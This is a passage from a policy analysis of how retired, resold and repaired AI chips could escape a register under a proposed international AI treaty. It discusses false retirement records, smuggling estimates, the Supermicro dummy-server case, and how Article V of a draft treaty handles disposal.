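| A100, used, on eBay | $2,000–4,000 | A Reddit comment that Laurent quotes |
| A100 in the October lot, with its share of everything else | About $6,200 | menow.fr |
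| H100, retired | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |
| H100, used, at the peak of scarcity in mid-2024 | Up to $50,000 | Hashrate Index |

Laurent (2026) cautions in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that such figures do not establish a market-wide discount on new chips. HOBI, which published *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, is a disposal firm that wants companies to sell through it. Hashrate Index says almost nobody covers the business market for used GPUs because most writing about used GPUs is for gamers.

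The closest thing to a general price measure is an index of resale prices from Barkr, a market-data firm. The index, which adjusts for the mix of GPU models, rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. The data include private transactions that outsiders cannot check, but if the direction is right, used chips gained value while Nvidia brought out a new generation.

Chips can also reach the secondhand market when nearly new. After the US restricted Chinese customers' use of overseas data centers in November 2026, owners began seeking buyers for thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The report identifies no confirmed buyers. Weak demand can also lead owners to sell. In April 2025, TechRadar's *Too many GPUs, not enough demand* reported that some Chinese AI data centers were removing idle Nvidia 4090D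 cards from their racks, refitting them with different coolers and selling them for roughly $2,700 to $5,500 each. Many of these centers were running below 20 percent of capacity and needed 70 percent to break even.

Dismantling overlaps with resale, because refurbishers build new systems from old parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* described a 2025 surge in Chinese firms stripping used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into inference machines. Some of those chips may have entered China unlawfully, but the engineering would be the same for lawful ones.

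None of this evidence shows how many AI chips change hands each year. Figures that combine reuse and recycling also don't show how many chips are still in use. If an operator reports reusing or recycling 90 percent of its old equipment, most of its chips may be running somewhere else, or a recycler may have melted most of them down. A register would need separate figures for reuse and recycling, and they would have to cover AI chips specifically rather than servers in general.

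### An old chip against a new one

Nvidia's published specifications give the peak speed of each chip at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and its maximum power.

| Chip | Introduced | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second per watt | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 | 1 |
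| B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

A B300 does eight times as much work as an A100 but only about 2.3 times as much per watt, because it draws far more power. The B300's advantage is larger in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the A100 does not support. Peak figures also overstate real performance. Patel and Nishball (2025) compared more than 2,000 H100s with newer systems in actual training. They warn that the comparison is less simple than Nvidia suggests.

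Old chips can be cheaper to buy than new ones for the same peak speed. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a GB300 rack, which holds 72 B300s, at up to $6.5 million. At that price, the seventeen racks needed to match the peak speed of the 9,600 A100s on eBay would cost about $110 million, nearly twice the asking price for the old cluster.

At full power, the 9,600 A100s would draw 3.8 megawatts, compared with 1.7 megawatts for the B300s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $1.5 million a year. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that extra cost, it would take well over a decade to cancel out the $50 million saved on the purchase. The real advantage of the A100s is smaller than these figures suggest, because old chips have less life left and come with weaker guarantees (Clubic notes that the eBay seller accepted no returns).

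A large cloud company that can't get more power for its site has good reason to sell its A100s. The 3.8 megawatts that run 9,600 A100s could run about 2,700 B300s, which would do more than twice as much work. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a data center at $8.5 million per megawatt with GB200s, close relatives of the B300, compared with $10.8 million in an earlier model with H100s. Part of that drop comes from a larger assumed site and updated prices. A buyer with spare power and less money has good reason to want the used A100s.

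### Whether retired chips are too old to matter

An AI agreement could ignore old chips if they were useless by the time they left service. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes the economic reasoning for thinking they are. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers what anyone will pay for the last one, and a glut of new chips could make the price of old ones collapse. By this reasoning, customers have little reason to rent a three-year-old H100 when Nvidia's Blackwell generation offers better value.

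Many customers were still paying for older chips in 2026. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, which comes from a lender with an interest in high chip prices, reports that the hourly price of an H100 rose from $2.71 in November 2025 to $3.12 in January 2026, just as Blackwell chips were expected to push it down. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes clusters as very hard to rent. According to Mint, the B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, which is about $2.84 per H100-equivalent. The dates differ, but customers seem to have paid about as much for a unit of computing on the older chip as on the newer one. This depends on chips being scarce, and if supply overtakes demand, the price collapse that Princeton CITP describes could still happen.

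A government that wants secret computing cares less about prices than about whether old chips can do the work, and large numbers of them can. At peak speed, the eBay cluster's 9,600 A100s equal about 3,000 H100s. If an H100 trains models six times as fast as an A100, the highest ratio Tom's Hardware gives, they equal 1,600. GATE assumes that the largest training run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would need 16 months to do as much, or about two and a half years at the six-to-one ratio. The chips are slow by 2026 standards, but one decommissioned cluster could eventually repeat the largest training run of two years earlier.

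Thousands of chips are useful for training only if a fast network connects them, and loose cards from different sellers would be much harder to combine. The eBay lot included its network equipment, with eight 200-gigabit network cards in each server. Memory is also a constraint, because each of these A100s has 40 GB. A model that takes up 400 GB would fill ten of them, with no room left for the computation. Inference is less demanding, because an operator can run many separate copies of a model on small groups of chips, and the groups do not need to communicate with each other.

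A secret site built from old chips would need more buildings, cooling and electricity for the same computing. Money can't easily remove this disadvantage, because all three are harder to hide than the chips. Matching the peak speed of the 16,384 H100s in the Llama 3 cluster would take about 52,000 A100s, and the chips alone would draw 21 megawatts instead of 11.5. For chips two or three generations older than the A100, the disadvantage may be large enough to justify leaving them off a register. In late 2026, six years after its introduction, the A100 had not reached that point.

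## How resale and false disposal records could supply undeclared computing

An owner who wants undeclared computing could take it from chips that a register already lists, by removing them from the list while they still work. For each owner and each period, a chip ledger would read:

*opening count + acquisitions − transfers − destruction − losses = closing count*

Transfers are chips that go to another holder by sale, gift or return to the maker. Destruction covers chips that are shredded or otherwise made unusable. Losses are chips that are stolen or that the owner can't find.

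As in nuclear accounting, inspectors can check chip counts by visiting the site, and they can check acquisitions and transfers against the other party's records. But reports of destroyed or lost chips, like measured discards of nuclear material, usually have no matching entry in anyone else's records.

An operator might start the year with 100,000 H100s, buy 8,000 and end with 100,000 in its data centers. The table gives three versions of that year.

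| | Honest year | False retirement | Unreported resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Acquisitions | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Recorded as destroyed | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Actually destroyed | 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Closing count the ledger implies | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,800 |
| Chips inspectors find | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Working chips missing from the declared sites | 0 | 800 | 800 |

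Inspectors find every chip they expect after the false retirements, but 800 fewer than they expect after the unreported sale. An owner who sells chips secretly therefore has to hide the shortfall, either with a false entry or by putting something in the racks that will pass for the missing hardware.

The owner could report the 800 chips as lost. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a draft US reporting rule that would record whether each chip is "declared lost". But 800 lost chips would raise questions, while 800 extra failures among 8,000 retirements might seem routine.

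### Four ways out of the register

False retirement requires someone to lie about what happened to the chip, but that person may not be the owner. A contractor could accept payment to shred chips, sell them instead, and send the owner a false destruction certificate. The owner would then file a false ledger in good faith.

Unreported resale hides who has a chip, not its condition. Sometimes the seller reports the sale truthfully but the buyer, perhaps a shell company or a firm in a country outside the agreement, reports nothing. The seller's records then balance, but they don't show where the chip goes after the buyer receives it. US law has begun to cover these later movements. According to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, a rule effective 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to, or moved within, Malaysia, Singapore,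 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Lawful resale can also supply undeclared computing, without a false record, if each lot is too small to declare. A register will probably need some minimum, because few governments would want a report on every workstation. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which proposed a register of exported chips with random inspections, suggested that purchases of eight or fewer could be exempt while that part of the market stayed small. Grunewald and Fist's draft rule would cover foreign transfers of more than 100 controlled items in any three months. If the rule counted each owner separately, an owner could sell 100 chips abroad each quarter, or 1,200 in three years, without a report. Two such owners could sell 2,400. If those chips were H100s, they would amount to 150 times the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in one proposed treaty.

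Grunewald and Fist warn that a buyer can combine many small orders into a much larger cluster. Small orders of restricted chips do occur. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* cites a Reuters finding that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US trade blacklist, bought two H200s from a local company for its management school. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, a US research group, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million that reached China through research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases don't show that anyone has assembled a large cluster from small orders, or that the original exports were lawful.

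Salvaged parts can be reused even when everyone is honest. An H100 module is a board that carries the processor, its memory and the circuits that supply power. If a power circuit fails, the owner may scrap the module and truthfully record it as dead. A repairer who buys several dead modules may get one or two of them working with parts from the rest. A rebuilt module may carry an identifier that is listed in the register as scrapped, or it may have no identifier that appears there.

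### An operator with 100,000 H100s

The size of the leak from false retirement is a product of four numbers:

*fleet × share retired each year × share of retirements recorded falsely × years*

The operator in the table retires 8 percent of its 100,000 chips each year and falsifies 10 percent of those retirements. Over three years, this yields 100,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 × 3 = 2,400 working chips. The 8 percent rate is illustrative and toward the upper end of published failure rates, though an owner may also retire chips that haven't failed.

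An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Grunewald and Fist assume that training uses 40 percent of it. At that rate, 2,400 chips perform

*2,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second*

They would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and 3 × 10²⁵ in a year of continuous work. They would need about 20 months to match the 5 × 10²⁵ operations that GATE assumes for the largest training run at the start of 2025.

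The answer depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. CNAS estimated an annual rate of about 1 percent from the A100's specification, about 5 percent after allowing for intensive use, and 28 percent from the average time to failure on Titan, a US supercomputer. The Titan figure probably overstates that machine's losses. The table uses these rates alongside the original case.

| Retired each year | Recorded falsely | Working chips gone in three years | Days to perform 10²⁴ operations |
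|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 300 | 96 |
| 5% | 10% | 1,500 | 19 |
| 8% | 1% | 240 | 121 |
| 8% | 10% | 2,400 | 12 |
| 8% | 50% | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| 28% | 10% | 8,400 | 3.4 |

An operator that falsely recorded too many chips as failed would risk detection, because its total number of retirements would look unusually high. However, nobody knows the true failure rate precisely enough to detect a modest excess. If inspectors knew that 7.2 percent of the operator's 100,000 chips should fail in a year, they would expect 7,200 failures. Chance would usually move that number by only about 80 either way, so 8,000 would stand out. Without a precise rate, the operator could blame the extra 0.8 percentage points on heat, heavy use or a bad batch. To make this comparison useful, inspectors would need failure records from many operators running the same model.

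The sum also leaves out several costs of running a secret site:

- **Further failures.** If 4 percent of the hidden chips died each year, and each year's 800 left in a single batch at its end, about 2,300 would still work after three years. Even at 28 percent a year, about 1,800 would remain, and 10²⁴ operations would take 16 days.
- **Networking.** If a poor network cut the chips' use from 40 percent to 10 percent, the same work would take 48 days.
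- **Power.** At 700 watts each, 2,400 H100s draw about 1.7 megawatts, before the rest of the servers and the cooling.

The network seems the hardest of these to do without for a large training run. A cheat who falsely recorded whole racks as retired would avoid much of that problem, but would need to explain why so many machines had failed together.

The value of the hidden chips also depends on their age. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that earlier chip generations were used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, for roughly four years. It adds that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used chips of the H100's generation. A chip falsely reported as failed in its first year would therefore provide several years of useful work, while one reported in its sixth year would be an older model of the kind already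 sold secondhand.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. After three more years at that rate, quarterly sales would be nearly 16 times as large, and 2,400 H100s would be negligible by comparison. Those chips would then matter less to an agreement that aims to preserve a balance between rivals, but they would be as useful as before for a forbidden training run of a fixed size.

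### What the smuggling estimates measure

Export controls test how well governments and companies track AI chips. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explains that the United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's top Blackwell and Rubin chips and takes a 25 percent cut of the H200 sales it permits. Large numbers of restricted chips still seem to have reached China.

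Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They started from news investigations and a search of three Chinese online platforms, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist caution that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeits.

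Grunewald and Fist's model has two smuggling routes. In one, 38 to 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other, up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, buying chips openly and passing some of them on. Grunewald and Fist give a 75 percent chance that only the vendor route was important in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. They run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

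The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells. If 75 vendors each sell 130 chips a month, the total is 117,000 a year, close to the published median of 140,000. At 17 a month, which is about the average Grunewald and Fist took from news reports, the total falls to roughly 15,000. At 1,000 a month, it rises to 900,000. They chose a wide range for sales per vendor because a few reported deals involved thousands of chips and because professional smugglers may avoid press coverage. Those are fair reasons, but the resulting median is an informed extrapolation rather than a count.

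A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers a longer period and uses a different unit. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing and a third of China's. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips reported as leaving legitimate supply chains, with a median of 530,000, and another from sales inside China, with a median of 700,000. The agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks because the sales estimate takes part of its method and data from Grunewald and Fist.

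The other estimate begins with alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. One is the Supermicro case, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the count doesn't show where they are, and no court has established that Megaspeed diverted them. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

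In estimating total chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been detected, within a wide range. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. If the true share is well above a quarter, the estimated total should be substantially lower.

Customs records provide another check, because each shipment should appear in both countries' records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The IAEA similarly compares shippers' and receivers' reports, but customs records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as how each country classifies or values the goods.

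These figures are far larger than the leak in the example. At the same rates of retirement and falsification, operators would need a combined fleet of 17.5 million H100s to supply 140,000 chips a year. In 2024, diverting new chips was a much faster way to get undeclared computing. Grunewald and Fist cite a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. That order equals three years of false retirements from the 100,000-chip fleet.

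### Dummy servers and the prosecutions of 2025–26

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to a US server maker with conspiring to send restricted servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune identifies the maker as Supermicro. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Inspectors in this case may well have counted servers that didn't work.

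Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines already sent to China, in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Some of the replicas were allegedly given serial-number labels and used again for a US Commerce Department inspection.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when the indictment became public. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other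 two. Supermicro is not a defendant. It told Fortune that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

If the account is right, the room passed a count by label because it held the expected number of boxes with the expected serial numbers, even though the computing hardware was in another country. To catch this, a chip inspector would need an equivalent of the radiation readings that expose dummy fuel assemblies, such as switching on a sample of machines. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates physical visits as effective but costly and video inspections as easier to stage.

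The alleged conspirators needed replicas because their records listed the servers as being in the warehouse. An owner who can claim that machines were scrapped doesn't need replicas. That claim would be hard to make about new servers on a large scale, since $2.5 billion worth of equipment doesn't plausibly fail within months of delivery. It becomes more believable as a fleet ages and large retirements become normal.

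Other US cases also concern diversion from the supply chain. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a US-based smuggling operation that the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. Epoch AI's count of cases includes one involving Hao Global, in which a plea deal indicates that 1,776 GPUs reached China. The larger documented schemes mostly involve buyers who obtained new hardware from manufacturers or distributors under false pretences. These schemes show that people will falsify records and deceive inspectors to move AI chips, but not how often anyone does so at the end of a chip's life.

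### What is known about retired chips

The evidence on retired chips is less direct, and the most useful comes from repair shops. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025, reported that around a dozen Chinese firms were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One handled up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month. At full capacity, the two would repair 8,400 chips a year, more than the total that the operator in the example retires.

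Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but Nvidia is not allowed to service restricted products there. Owners who can't get a warranty replacement therefore have a strong reason to repair their chips. Repair shops diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory and replace broken parts, and one charges between $1,400 and $2,800 a chip. That is cheap compared with the $15,000 to $20,000 that the disposal firm HOBI gives for a retired H100.

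This weakens any rule that treats a failed chip as permanently unusable. An operator in a country with normal warranty service may scrap a module that a shop in Shenzhen would repair in a few weeks. BNN Bloomberg also quotes Nvidia as saying that using restricted products without its support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The customers evidently disagree, although Nvidia may be right that such chips are less reliable. The report describes chips already in use in China, many of which had run constantly for years. It does not say that the shops buy scrapped modules from abroad, so it suggests that cross-border salvage is possible but does not document it.

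Chips could also be falsely retired for profit. At HOBI's prices, the 800 chips that the example's operator falsely retires each year would sell for $12 million to $16 million, while having a contractor shred them would bring in little or nothing for scrap. That much money could tempt a single dishonest employee or disposal firm, even without a government's backing.

Restricted buyers may pay more than those prices. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more in China than lawful ones did in the United States. By 2026, Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, citing the Financial Times, reported that a server with eight B300s sold for about $1.1 million on the Chinese black market and about $400,000 in the United States, a difference of nearly $90,000 a chip. The premium on a used H100 could be much smaller than on these new machines.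 But the black-market price of B300 servers rose partly because the United States was closing the routes for new chips, and buyers who can no longer get a B300 may settle for hardware that its owner has recorded as scrap.

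## What a declaration of retired chips would contain

Falsely recording a chip as scrapped would achieve much less if the chip stayed on the register until an outside body had certified its destruction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty with this rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's.

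Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track the chips that could perform them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Article V of the draft appears to be the most detailed public proposal for declaring and retiring AI chips.

### How Article V treats a retired chip

Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its larger groups of AI chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The state would update it at least every 90 days.

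A state would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first, and the state would report the move as soon as practicable.

Under the draft, broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody could salvage or resell components from retired hardware without express authorization. The draft leaves the details of the destruction certificate to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

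In the earlier example, an operator with 100,000 H100s bought 8,000 more, destroyed 7,200 and hid 800 by recording them as destroyed. Under Article V, only the 7,200 chips with certificates leave the register. Inspectors therefore expect 100,800 chips but find 100,000, the same shortfall that an unreported sale of 800 chips would leave. To hide the shortfall, the operator would need 800 false certificates or 800 convincing dummies in the storeroom.

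Article VI of the draft gives operators another motive to exaggerate failures. It would let the coalition's governing council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows for "replacement of aging chips". If reported retirements helped set that level, an operator that falsely reported 800 failures could keep 800 hidden chips and also have a claim to 800 new ones.

Article V is inconsistent about which chips it covers. The register includes only groups of chips above a size threshold, but the paragraphs on transfers and retirement refer to AI chips in general. Read literally, those paragraphs would require an owner to notify an international body before selling a single H100. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they explain in their notes that they chose not to require registration of every sale. A final text would need to state which chips these duties cover and what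 happens when a registered chip moves to an owner whose holdings are too small to register.

### Where the threshold falls

The draft calls a group of chips a "covered chip cluster" if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between them, or share work over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore qualify.

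The memory limit is especially relevant to old chips, because a buyer of secondhand A100s would reach it before the computing limit. An A100 is about 0.3 times as fast as an H100, so an owner would need 51 A100s to exceed the computing limit. But 33 with 40 GB each exceed the memory limit, and 17 are enough if each has 80 GB.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires a training run to be monitored. They would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search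 may become quite difficult below 100.

### Earlier chip accounts and owner directories

In 2023, Baker outlined a system of chip accounts to show that inspectors could check such accounts, without recommending it as policy. A state would declare to an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip and each machine that makes such chips. Except for limited periods in transit, owners could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities" that destroy them.

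Under these rules, a retired chip would have to stay at permitted locations, except in transit, until it was destroyed. Repair shops and resellers are not on the list, so they would probably have to register as storage sites. Baker also suggests that storage sites and data centers could have to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it. Otherwise, an operator could answer every request to see a chip by claiming that it had just left.

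*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that would link each chip's unique identifier to its final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. If an owner reported that many chips had been lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the inspecting authority could investigate whether the owner was lying.

This is a lighter rule than Article V because it relies on the owner's report unless something prompts an investigation. Shavit's expectation that large losses will be rare is reasonable for fires and thefts, but large operators scrap chips every year. If an operator sends 8,000 failed chips to a recycler, the remains will be unrecognizable, and an investigator would have no obvious reason to suspect 800 of the chips.

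*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a registry that would track the most advanced chips from fabrication to destruction. Makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and if a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. This would give owners a good reason to check their disposal firms, because if a contractor sold chips it had promised to shred and no handover had been recorded, the owner would be responsible.

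Belfield thinks such a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These six could report many first sales, but others also trade used chips. If one of the six had sold a reseller the 9,600 A100s that appeared on eBay in October 2026, its report would have identified the reseller but not the reseller's customer.

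### Later verification reports and US rules

More recent work on verification also covers missing chips, though it often starts from what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared uses. The second part includes verifying that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips, either of which could be built from chips falsely declared retired.

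*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers resale more directly. Data center operators would register their chips and the chips' locations, and the registry would record the new owner after each resale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up within a year. They also wanted governments to start tracking H100 resales in 2025, before any agreement existed, because millions of AI chips were already in use without central tracking.

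US export controls mainly govern who may receive or rent a chip, so they cover resale better than destruction. An owner in Malaysia now needs a licence to move advanced chips within the country, but an owner who claims to have scrapped them reports no transfer to anyone. In the United States, the duties that Compute Law Blog lists for retiring chips concern stored data, electronic waste and exports, and none requires the owner to tell a register what happened to the chips.

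The reporting rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted would go further by recording whether an owner had declared a chip lost. But it is a think tank's proposal, and a lost chip may still work. Scher and Thiergart noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might require large computing providers to report the locations of their AI data centers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

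### When a chip is practicably irrecoverable

Nuclear waste leaves the accounts in a sequence that a chip register could copy:

| Step | Nuclear waste | Retired chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the accounts | The IAEA determines that recovery would cost more than producing similar material | An outside body determines that recovery would cost more than obtaining the same computing capacity |
| Location | The state reports where certain waste is | The state reports where retired chips and usable parts are |
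| Before recovery | The state gives 180 days' notice of processing | The state gives notice before anyone repairs a chip or salvages its parts |
| Return | Safeguards apply again before recovery starts | The chip returns to the active list before repair starts |

The notice period would need to be much shorter for chips than for nuclear waste. A state has to prepare a shielded plant to recover plutonium from cemented waste, while a repair shop can fix a circuit board in weeks. If owners had to wait six months before each repair, many would probably discard the chip or ignore the rule. Article V's 14 days is easier to comply with, and inspectors would still learn of the repair before it began because owners would give notice before sending the chip to the workshop.

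The cost test has a clear result for most retired chips. Sixteen new H100s cost $500,000, or about $31,000 each. The repair prices below are those BNN Bloomberg reported from China.

| Condition of the H100 | What recovery takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working, but surplus | Shipping and installation | Fails the test |
| Faulty power circuit | A repair at $1,400–2,800, or 4 to 9 percent of the price of a new chip | Fails |
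| Dead processor on a sound board | A new processor, though the other parts are still usable | The processor may pass, but the parts do not |
| Shredded processor and memory | Manufacture of a new chip | May pass |

A working chip that changes hands is therefore far from irrecoverable, and a register should record its sale as a transfer. A shredded processor counts as irrecoverable because nobody can put its circuits back together, but only if the shredder received that processor and left no usable pieces. The third row helps explain why Article V restricts the salvage of components, since repairers can rebuild one module with parts from others.

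Neither of the other grounds for ending safeguards transfers well to chips. Running a processor doesn't consume it the way a reactor consumes uranium. Chips also remain recoverable after being sold one at a time to many buyers, which might seem like dilution. If an owner sold 1,000 H100s to 1,000 people, someone could buy them back for $15 million to $20 million at HOBI's prices, while 1,000 new ones would cost about $31 million. Scattered chips would fail the cost test too, so an exemption for small owners needs some other justification, such as the low risk that each owner poses.

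Choosing the right price for comparison is harder. A cheat wants chips that nobody is counting, and a new chip bought openly would go on the register, so the fair comparison is with the black-market price of an equivalent chip, which may be far higher. For a government that can't buy advanced chips at any price, even a very expensive repair could be worthwhile. A tenfold margin, like the one the nuclear consultants of 2016 wanted for plutonium, would require the recovery of a $31,000 chip to cost more than $310,000, and any chip with a realistic prospect of repair would fail that test.

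### One chip through failure, repair and resale

Article V's register would not record a chip's condition, because the draft treats every chip as working until its destruction. A useful disposal record would need to add the chip's status and the reason and evidence for any change. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a precedent for listing retirements item by item. It named the warships that each country had to scrap.

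The entries below follow an imaginary H100 with the identifier H100-0417-5582. Its first owner, Larkhill Cloud, has a large declared data center.

| Date | Status | Reason | Holder and location | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2028 | Failed, in storage | Faulty power circuit | Larkhill Cloud, Brightwater data center | Maintenance ticket, test log, photograph of the serial number |
| 20 March 2028 | Failed, at repairer | Sent for repair; notice given on 6 March | Merrow Electronics, Dock Street workshop | Approval, shipping papers, repairer's receipt |
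| 11 April 2028 | Working, at repairer | Power circuit replaced | Merrow Electronics, Dock Street workshop | Test log, record of where the new part came from |
| 26 April 2028 | Working, sold | No longer needed by Larkhill; notice given on 12 April | Tern Analytics, Harbour Road office | Approval, invoice, buyer's receipt |

The chip was out of use for less than six weeks, and "retired" would never have been a good description of it. If the register had only two categories, active and retired, the chip would have been removed in March, even though it was working again in April.

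Two of these entries depend on records from both sides. For example, Larkhill reports sending the chip and Merrow reports receiving it. Only Larkhill's records support the first entry, but inspectors can ask to see the chip in storage. If the owner had instead recorded the chip as shredded on 3 March, inspectors could have checked only the certificate.

A repairer can move a processor to another board, so an entry should link the serial number on the label to the identifier burned into the processor, if there is one that inspectors can read. If Merrow sent back a different module, the old one would stay on the list under Merrow's name.

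After the sale, the chip can drop off the register through the gap in Article V. If Tern has seven other H100s in its office, it now has eight, which is below the threshold, so it can keep them outside a declared facility and off the register. A working chip has then left the list without anyone lying. If Tern later buys nine more, its 17 H100s will form a covered cluster, but the state may not notice unless Tern reports the purchases. Shavit's directory would still have listed Tern as the chip's owner. Article V could do the same at little extra cost if registered chips stayed on the list until they were destroyed, whoever owned them.

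### Exempting small holdings and old chips

Any exemption by size would let an owner avoid the rules by spreading chips out. The 2,400 H100s that the example's operator could hide over three years would fit into 150 lots of 16, each too small to be a covered cluster. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid the rules and rotating chips between sites, and it would count the lots together if somebody joined them for a training run. But to apply these provisions, an inspector would first have to know that the lots existed and belonged together.

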